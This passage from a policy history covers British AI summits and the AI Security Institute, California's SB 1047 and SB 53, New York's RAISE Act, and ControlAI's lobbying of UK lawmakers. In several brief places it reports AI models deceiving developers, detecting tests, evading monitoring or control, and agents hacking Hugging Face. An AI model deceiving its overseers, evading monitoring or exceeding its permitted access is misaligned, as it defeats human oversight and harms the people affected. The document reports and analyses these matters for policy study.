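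Other governments copied Britain's AI Safety Institute. A year after the Bletchley summit, the institute counted ten equivalent bodies in an international network. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, for which Britain brought together more than 100 experts, with a panel nominated by over 30 governments.

### The American steps

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House to let outsiders test their systems, protect model weights and develop ways of labelling AI-generated content. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed the executive order that made developers of the largest models report to the government. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) contrasted Sunak's talk of doomsday with the order, which dealt with bias, lost jobs and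 national security. But the order also directed agencies that fund life science to guard against AI-designed biological threats.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He could do this with a signature because Congress had never passed it. The companies' commitments had no legal force and relied on campaigners and journalists to notice when a company broke one. The British institute's American counterpart had about a tenth of the British institute's budget. It survived, but the administration removed "safety" from its name in 2025.

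### What else could explain the British turn

ChatGPT and GPT-4, the obvious alternative to the statement as an explanation, can explain why governments acted on AI in 2023, but not why Britain chose loss of control as the subject of its summit. Without these products, few ministers would have read anything about AI. But they were available in the United States too, and the White House responded chiefly with rules about bias, jobs and security.

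But the same comparison also weakens the case for the statement's influence. American officials read it too, and its most prominent company signatories ran American firms or firms owned by American ones. If the statement influenced the British government much more than the American one, something in Britain must explain the difference.

Sunak wanted the summit partly because Britain was looking for a role. It had left the European Union and trailed far behind the United States in AI, and Sunak was unpopular and had an election coming. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told ITPro Today that the prime minister chose existential risk so as not to duplicate work in forums such as the G7. That gave Britain a subject no other government had claimed. These motives convincingly explain why Sunak wanted a summit and why he chose this subject, but the warnings were also necessary.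 A prime minister could hardly have built a summit around extinction in 2022, before leading scientists and chief executives had signed a warning about it. Tudorache also thought that warnings had woken Britain up, but he credited the pause letter of March.

Politico linked Sunak's pivot on AI to Silicon Valley and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and has long funded work on existential risk. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) pointed out that Hassabis had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company of Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak prepare the summit. In Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), the same campaign group warned that private interests might unduly influence the taskforce. These reports establish connections but do not show that any decision would have gone differently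 without them. They do make it likely that some of the people advising ministers were already worried about extinction. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank not known for that worry, also wanted the taskforce to report directly to the prime minister, so people with other motives supported the arrangement too.

The companies also cooperated. Sunak needed access to their models and their attendance at the summit, and he got both without asking for a law. If he had started with a licensing bill, their executives might have been much less helpful. The British case is therefore good evidence that a warning can put a subject on the agenda when the companies concerned endorse it, but it is poor evidence of what happens when they resist.

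### The complaint about present harms

On the eve of the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, wrote to Sunak calling the event a missed opportunity. They complained that a closed meeting dominated by large technology companies had shut out the workers and communities already affected by AI. Their examples were people who lose their job because of an algorithm, or whose postcode counts against them when they apply for a loan. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, made a similar argument to ITPro Today and called for democratic regulation and independent oversight.

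Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, partly sided with them. Her office helped get civil society leaders invited, and in London she asked whether losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for an elderly man.

Defenders of the summit replied that other forums were already dealing with such harms. Hassabis added that nobody should wait until just before artificial general intelligence arrives to discuss its risks. Hendrycks had said in May that societies can manage several risks at once. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill acknowledged the criticism of the narrow guest list and doom-laden focus, but thought Sunak deserved credit for attempting global leadership.

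The reply is more convincing about international policy than about British policy. A two-day meeting can reasonably have one subject, and the G7 did publish a code of conduct for AI companies that week. But the code was voluntary, and the British government had decided against new legislation on present harms two months before the summit was announced. That timing also weakens the accusation that talk of extinction crowded out a British law on discrimination or work, since there was no such bill. The summit did take up the prime minister's attention, and the critics had good reason to want some of it.

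### From safety to action to impact

Later summits kept the format but gradually moved away from safety. Safety was still central at Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment, jobs and the public interest. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text contained too little on national security.

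India named its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit and concentrated on development and access. By then Sunak had advisory roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, says he had recently appeared in Delhi with the Labour politician David Lammy, "selling Britain" to AI leaders, and describes him as "paid to keep the regulators at bay". We can't infer his motives in 2023 from roles he took later, but they won't reassure anyone who thought at the time that he was courting the companies. In the interview, Sunak regrets not speaking to the country more about the changes AI would bring, and he worries mainly about jobs.

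Extinction quickly disappeared from the programme, partly because each summit's host sets the agenda. Sunak had included it, and no treaty or permanent secretariat obliged the French and Indian hosts to keep it.

### The institute and the missing law

The institute has lasted much better. It has survived three prime ministers from two parties, and in 2026 it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to Cavanaugh and Singer's *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026).

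In February 2025, in the same week as the Paris summit, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth, its chair, maintained that the focus had always been on security. But Fortune (2025) reported that Sunak had also asked the institute to study social bias and the manipulation of public opinion, and that it had invited grant applications on these topics. The government did not tell Fortune who would monitor bias instead. The institute would no longer focus on the harms that civil society had wanted on the agenda at Bletchley, but it continued its tests for weapons risks and loss of control.

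Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but Britain still has no such law. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's bills, did not include one on AI (IAPP, 2026). In the autumn the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought this overstated. A developer who copies protected works without a licence risks a civil lawsuit, which falls well short of a ban.

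In October the British government proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Ministers could choose never to use this power, whereas a duty on developers would apply to every new model.

MPs want AI companies to have a legal duty to cooperate with the institute. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in British AI safety rules. Companies do not have to give the institute access to a model, nobody has to report incidents, and no authority can stop a release. The committee praised the institute but said that it "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when a company and public testers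 disagree about a danger.

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected an AI law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main fear was that Britain would lose access to the best models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, officials fear, more narrowly, that a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American systems.

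The access that Sunak won without a law is now used as an argument against passing one. The Mythos case gives this some support, since the European Union has a binding AI law and did not get the same access. But the British institute also has some of the most experienced testers in any government, which would explain Anthropic's choice just as well. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Doing so would test how much the companies value the British market, which ministers have avoided since 2023, when officials stopped seeking the models' weights in order to keep the companies friendly.

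## Catastrophic risk in California and New York law, 2024 to 2025

British ministers delayed a law on frontier AI, partly to keep the companies' cooperation, but the legislature in California, the companies' home state, passed two bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed a lighter bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Legislators have to be more precise about "catastrophe" than campaigners do. They must decide how many deaths count, which models could cause them, and what companies must do in advance.

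### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement a year earlier. Extinction does not come up in the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). They warn of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and the bill defines "critical harm" as any of the following, if a model caused it or "materially enabled" it:

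- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same toll from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Harm from a chatbot that repeated a textbook's account of a toxin would not have counted, but harm from one that talked a novice through steps missing from the textbook might have. The bill set no minimum number of deaths for "mass casualties".

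California's bill SB 1047 would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as expensive adaptations of them. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety plan precise enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the bill required the developer to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. It also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

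The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to the public, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one. For a model with a computing bill of $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and then $30 million. A court could also award damages or order the developer to stop.

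### Were the harms speculative?

Hinton and Bengio backed SB 1047. Wiener argued that people usually wait for a technology to do harm and then wring their hands, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. He also made a much less alarming case for the bill, calling it a "commonsense measure" that would write into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought it anyway. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation.

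Opponents also called the harms speculative, and it is true that no AI model had caused mass casualties by 2024. But this is a much weaker objection to the duties, because a company can guard its model, write a plan and run tests whether or not a catastrophe is likely, and an auditor can check that it did. The percentage fines required actual harm or an imminent threat, so a developer whose model hurt nobody would mostly have paid for tests, audits and paperwork.

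The objection is stronger against the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Suppose a company finds that novices complete three of the ten steps towards a dangerous pathogen with a search engine and four with its new model. The bill did not settle whether that extra step would make release unreasonable. It listed four factors for a court to consider, including whether the developer's safety plan was worse than its rivals', but a plan can match every rival's and still be inadequate. Ball later raised the same problem in his debate with Tegmark.

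### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) rejected the bill even though he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

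Newsom's complaints that SB 1047 covered both too little and too much are consistent if the underlying problem is that training cost is a poor measure of danger. The bill's text partly supports him. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation. The agency could not have brought a cheaply trained model under the law, however dangerous it turned out to be.

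Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen AI bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* mentions laws against election deepfakes and protections for Hollywood workers. California thus enacted laws on present harms that year but not on catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about catastrophic risk crowded out present harms. Newsom also noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor might not want to annoy them regardless of the evidence, and his veto message doesn't show how much that mattered to him.

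### The working group's answer

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Its final report, published in June 2025, neither endorsed nor opposed any bill.

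In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) respond to the charge that warnings about AI risk are speculative. They argue that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. For example, they write that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. Following the International AI Safety Report, they list scams, bias and privacy violations as established harms, and put AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among those with "unclear but growing evidence". They advise officials to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

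They also described what had changed since the veto. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and one of them outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Several companies' models had shown signs of deceiving their developers, and models could often detect when they were being tested.

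Much of this evidence came from the developers' own documents, and a company that publishes such findings voluntarily can also stop. Bommasani and colleagues drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which had suppressed research on their products, but said they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies. They recommended what they called a "trust but verify" approach, with compulsory disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and an incident-reporting system. Legislators could enact these measures without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was. The governor had chosen the group, so he would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed its advice.

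### From liability to disclosure

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on the report and cited it in its findings. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) differs from the vetoed bill on nearly every point.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Critical harm": mass casualties or, in most cases, $500 million of damage | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |
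| Loss of control | Serious crimes by a model with limited oversight | Certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model with no meaningful oversight, or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies | Every developer of such a model | Every such developer, but most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
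| Safety plan | Must reflect reasonable care to avoid critical harm | The developer sets its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report that covers the risks |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
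| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud providers | Must check customers who could be training a covered model | No such duty |

SB 1047 would have let a court find a company's safety plan too weak. Under SB 53, the attorney general can fine a large developer for having no plan, violating its plan or misleading the public about it, but not for choosing a weak one. A developer may also loosen its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

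SB 53 also requires developers to report fewer incidents than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have given a developer 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Its rules for harmful incidents would probably not cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 either, unless it injured somebody or did enormous damage. SB 53 makes one exception, which applies even when nobody is hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

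That clause describes just what safety researchers had warned about, as does "evading the control" of a developer, a phrase with no equivalent in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. The legal language about losing control of AI became more explicit, even though developers' duties became lighter.

Some of the changes that made SB 53 less strict came very late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators dated two days before the final vote, lists changes made to address opponents' concerns. They removed the outside audits due to begin in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee had approved the stricter version by 10 votes to none, so the changes were not needed to win over its members. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records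 the Senate's final approval by 29 votes to 8.

### How the argument changed

In 2024 Wiener had urged people to get ahead of a disaster. In 2025 he said SB 53 would show that safety does not stifle success. Anthropic supported the bill. In a letter that the committee reprinted, it favoured disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before and said the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did. It also argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety work to keep up with rivals.

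Anthropic was asking the state to require its rivals to do what it already did, which is a mild form of the self-interest that critics of AI warnings suspect. But this is not a convincing case of regulatory capture, because SB 53 puts most of its burden on the largest firms and spares smaller ones, while rules designed to protect established companies would normally do the reverse.

Opponents' language had also changed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, wrote that the bill failed to address the "very real risks" of small but malicious models, and pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This objection suggests that the groups did not consider catastrophic harm a fantasy, but it also suited their case against the bill, and they said they had raised it against SB 1047 too. The rest of their letter was about trade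 secrets, whistleblowers and million-dollar fines for paperwork errors.

The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics, such as company size, but legislators used a revenue threshold anyway. They also dropped audits from the bill, although the group had favoured outside evaluation. The group's report gave SB 53 its structure and much of its authority, but bargaining determined how demanding the law would be.

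### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. The bill as passed set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, through chapter amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to bring the act close to the California law. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

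Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would approve her changes in the new year. The state Senate approved them in January by 58 votes to 1, the Assembly approved them in March, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026).

The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version protected whistleblowers, but the new article has no section on them. New York is stricter than California in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services that oversees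 the law, and they must file a statement of their ownership and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

### What the alarm contributed

Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it, so prominent warnings were not enough by themselves to get a bill past the governor. A year later he signed another Wiener bill on the same subject, with a similar threshold. In the meantime Wiener had dropped liability, the governor's own experts had reported, test results had become more worrying, and a leading developer had given its support. Since all four changed together, nobody can say which one was decisive. The redrafting looks most important to me, but only because Newsom had objected to the first bill's design and never to its purpose.

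The warnings still helped determine what SB 53 was about, which the redrafting could not do. The committee's analysis of the bill cites the extinction statement as evidence that experts fear losing control of AI, and SB 53 lists loss of control among the dangers that justify the law. If people had not spent years describing that danger, a bill on AI transparency would more likely have dealt with bias or privacy. SB 1047 also gave the governor a reason to commission the report that SB 53 relied on.

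Worry about other harms helped too. SB 53's registered supporters included the Future of Life Institute, several AI safety groups, the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Little in the bill concerns jobs or children, so the last three were probably backing the general idea of holding AI companies to account. The University of California, another supporter, stood to host a public computing cluster that the bill proposed. The wider public was less united. In a 2023 survey that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48 per cent of Californians felt worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent felt optimistic or excited. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) nonetheless claimed strong public support for SB 1047.

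### The laws in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must now publish and follow a safety plan, report on the risks of each new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public can see the plans and model reports, with redactions, but not the incident reports or internal summaries. California's first anonymised account of incidents is not due until 2027, so outsiders have had little way to judge how well the law worked in its first year. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

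New York's AI oversight office opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Incident reports will be exempt from public records law in New York as well, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out. In September Hochul had said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 would have required a kill switch two years earlier.

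Illinois has followed with a similar law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The main threat to these laws is federal pre-emption, meaning national law overriding state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so agencies have to persuade a court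 or Congress has to legislate. New York still opened its portal eleven months after the order.

Congress could weaken these rules much more. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and both states can let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard at least as strict. A weaker federal law that barred states from going further would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

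## Briefing British lawmakers on extinction, 2024 to 2026

The findings of California's first AI safety bill warned of weapons and cyberattacks but not of extinction. In Britain, by contrast, a non-profit called ControlAI asked lawmakers to sign a text with the word "extinction" in its first sentence. From late 2024 its staff approached members of Parliament (MPs), members of the House of Lords (peers) and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and 125 of them had signed by May 2026. An MP later introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but the government refused to support it.

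### What the lawmakers signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, as they did in the 2023 extinction statement. The second praises specialised AI for its use in science and medicine, then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third asks Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

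The statement commits a signatory to less than it seems to. It attributes the point about extinction to experts, so a lawmaker need only agree that the experts made it. The claim signatories make in their own name is about security. The promise of regulation came from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without asking for more than the party had already offered voters. The statement does not ask for a ban. But an opponent could easily have quoted the word "extinction" to make an MP look foolish, and the first staffers and MPs to see the text told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word.

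### The briefing

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it began briefing lawmakers. Leticia García Martínez, who led the briefings, describes the method in a May 2025 post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Staff wrote to lawmakers until they got an answer, offered a 45-minute briefing and asked at the end for an introduction to a colleague. Many lawmakers accepted because they had nobody else to ask about AI. MPs typically have three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems. Between 80 and 85 per cent of the lawmakers in these meetings knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots.

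The briefers began with the 2023 statement, because an unknown adviser who says that AI could kill everyone has to prove it on the spot. They handed it to lawmakers and let them find Altman, Amodei and Hassabis among the signatories. They then explained that such people might be worried because developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line, do not understand well how they work, and are giving them more and more freedom to act. They compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them, and cited a YouGov poll they had commissioned in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted the same for AI.

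Two years after the three chief executives signed, a campaign for binding rules on their companies was citing their signatures as its first piece of evidence. Some lawmakers suspected that the executives were just advertising their products. The briefers answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to do the same. Another lawmaker was confident that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, because "that is what boards are for".

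Halfway through one explanation, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that practical next steps came much earlier in briefings after that. Witte's model of fear appeals predicts that frightened listeners who see no remedy tend to drop the subject. Lawmakers who accept the threat are unusually able to act on it. They can put a question to a minister, speak in a debate or table an amendment, and ControlAI had a draft bill ready for any MP who wanted one.

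### Counting the supporters

The campaign published several totals, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Briefings in Britain | Supporters | Share who signed after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians | Not given | About 1 in 3 |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person | Over 100 | Not given |
| March 2026 | Not given separately | Over 110 | About 1 in 2 |
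| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5 per cent |

The March figures come from a post by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (Andrea 2026). The post's total of 279 lawmakers briefed includes lawmakers in other countries. The May figures come from lgonza, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum for Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster supporters were split almost evenly between MPs and peers.

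The briefings alone cannot account for all 125 signatures. If 48.5 per cent of about 160 meetings led to a signature, they produced 78 at most, so nearly 50 people signed without being persuaded in a meeting. According to lgonza, ControlAI's British subscribers sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, which led directly to five to ten signatures. Most of the remaining signatories presumably followed colleagues. García Martínez remembers the first ten supporters as the hardest to win. The number then rose steadily with the briefings to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and each new signature took less work.

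The success rate also rose, from a third over the first 70 briefings to nearly half over all 160, which means that about 60 per cent of the later meetings must have ended in a signature. The briefers had practised, and lawmakers who had seen trusted colleagues sign had less to fear. Some of the rise may come from how signatures were counted, because a person briefed in March 2025 who signed that November counts as a failure in the earlier figure and a success in the later one.

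Nearly all these numbers come from the campaign itself, though anyone can check the supporters' names, which it publishes. By these numbers, the staffers' prediction was wrong, but it is unclear whether the word "extinction" helped, because ControlAI never offered a milder text to a comparable group of lawmakers. A statement that mentioned only national security might have collected 200 signatures, or 60. The missing comparison matters because warnings of extinction did badly with the general public in some experiments. The lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were also a small and probably sympathetic minority. About 42 per cent of the 140 introductory briefings were with MPs or their staff, so they reached roughly one MP in eleven.

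García Martínez also credits two outside causes. Deepfakes, especially sexualised images that new tools produced in large numbers, led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was good enough. AI was also visibly improving. When a lawmaker comes to a briefing because of deepfakes and signs a statement about extinction before leaving, that is slight evidence that the two concerns need not compete.

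### Comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and political setting. For each, they estimated how many people signed up, how long it took, and how many staff worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | Sign-ups | Time | Staff on Parliament | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
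| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Sign the statement |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | Back a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | Back a referendum on EU membership |
| Conservative Environment Network | 80 now, over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Join a group with broad green principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | Up to 2, informally | Sign letters against net zero policies |
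| Results UK | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | Join all-party groups |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Sign a motion for a climate law |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | Sign an online pledge |
| Greenpeace | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown | Pledge to vote on climate |

They concluded that ControlAI was the fastest or nearly the fastest of the comparable campaigns, and had the fewest resources and advantages. The strongest point in its favour is that the subject was new. The climate campaigns began after Parliament had accepted that climate change was a problem, and the People's Pledge began when 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

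The speed is less clear. The comparison counts from December 2024, which gives ControlAI about 94 new supporters a year. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, and counting the full twenty months lowers the rate to about 75. Friends of the Earth gained nearly 120 a year, all of them MPs, though it had more staff and a motion is easy to sign. The People's Pledge won 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI won about 46 in a year and a half. An MP's signature is worth more to a campaign than a peer's, since MPs must defend it to voters and decide which government holds office.

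The comparison also has an obvious conflict of interest, which its authors disclose. Some ControlAI staff founded and belong to Torchbearer Community, ControlAI commented on the draft, and the conclusion recommends giving ControlAI more money. To their credit, their table includes the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that achieved far more. Eighteen months after that campaign began, the government put a climate bill in the Queen's Speech, and the bill became law in 2008. Friends of the Earth had by then signed up 64 per cent of MPs.

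### Debates and hearings

Speeches are a better sign than signatures of whether lawmakers took the danger seriously, because signing a statement takes only a minute. On 10 December 2025 the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber for MPs. MPs cannot call votes there, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that reprints Hansard, the official record.

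The Lords held two debates the following month, and ControlAI claims credit for both. Hansard, as reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2026), partly supports this. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked ControlAI for helping to prepare his speech. He asked the government to publicly recognise that superintelligence could cause extinction, prevent anyone from building it in Britain, and seek an international ban. But he could well have asked his formal question to ministers without ControlAI. He mentioned a lifelong interest in the subject and a speech on it two years earlier, and the question, which the House of Lords Library quotes, was about a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, that autonomous AI might evade human control.

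Seven of the first nine speakers that day appear on ControlAI's list of supporters. Several of them quickly moved on to other dangers. Baroness Kidron discussed dependence on American technology firms, and Baroness Foster discussed talking teddy bears and chatbots that harm children. Baroness Bennett, who is not on the list, began from "a position of some scepticism" about human-level AI and spoke about power cuts.

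On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who also thanked ControlAI, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Peers disagreed more in this debate. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international rules "our only hope", and the Bishop of Hereford also wanted a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko considered it unenforceable and preferred a consultation on whether to compel companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute. Lord Stevenson wanted an assurance that the government would not suppress the technology at all. Even peers who accepted the danger disagreed about the remedy, which a short statement had let them avoid discussing.

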